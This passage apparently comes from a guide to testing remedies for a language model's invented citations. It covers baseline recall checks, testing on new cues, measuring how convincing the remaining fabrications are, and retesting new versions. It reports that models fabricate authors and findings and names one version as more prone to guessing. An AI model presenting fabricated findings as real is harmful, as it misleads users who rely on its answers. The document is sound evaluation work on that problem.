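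The well-known papers in the test will show whether the remedy has simply made the model less useful. Before applying the remedy, the experimenter should check which findings from the obscure papers the model can recall. Otherwise, when the model abstains, the experimenter can't tell whether it would have fabricated an answer or given a correct one.

A remedy that involves training should be tested on new papers and new kinds of cue. A model trained to be careful about invented authors and journals might still fabricate when a user mentions a university or a grant number. The experimenter should also measure the confidence and detail of the remaining fabrications, since a remedy could halve their number and leave the rest as convincing as before. The whole test should be repeated when the developer releases a new version, which may be more likely to guess than the old one, as Claude Fable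 5.1 was.
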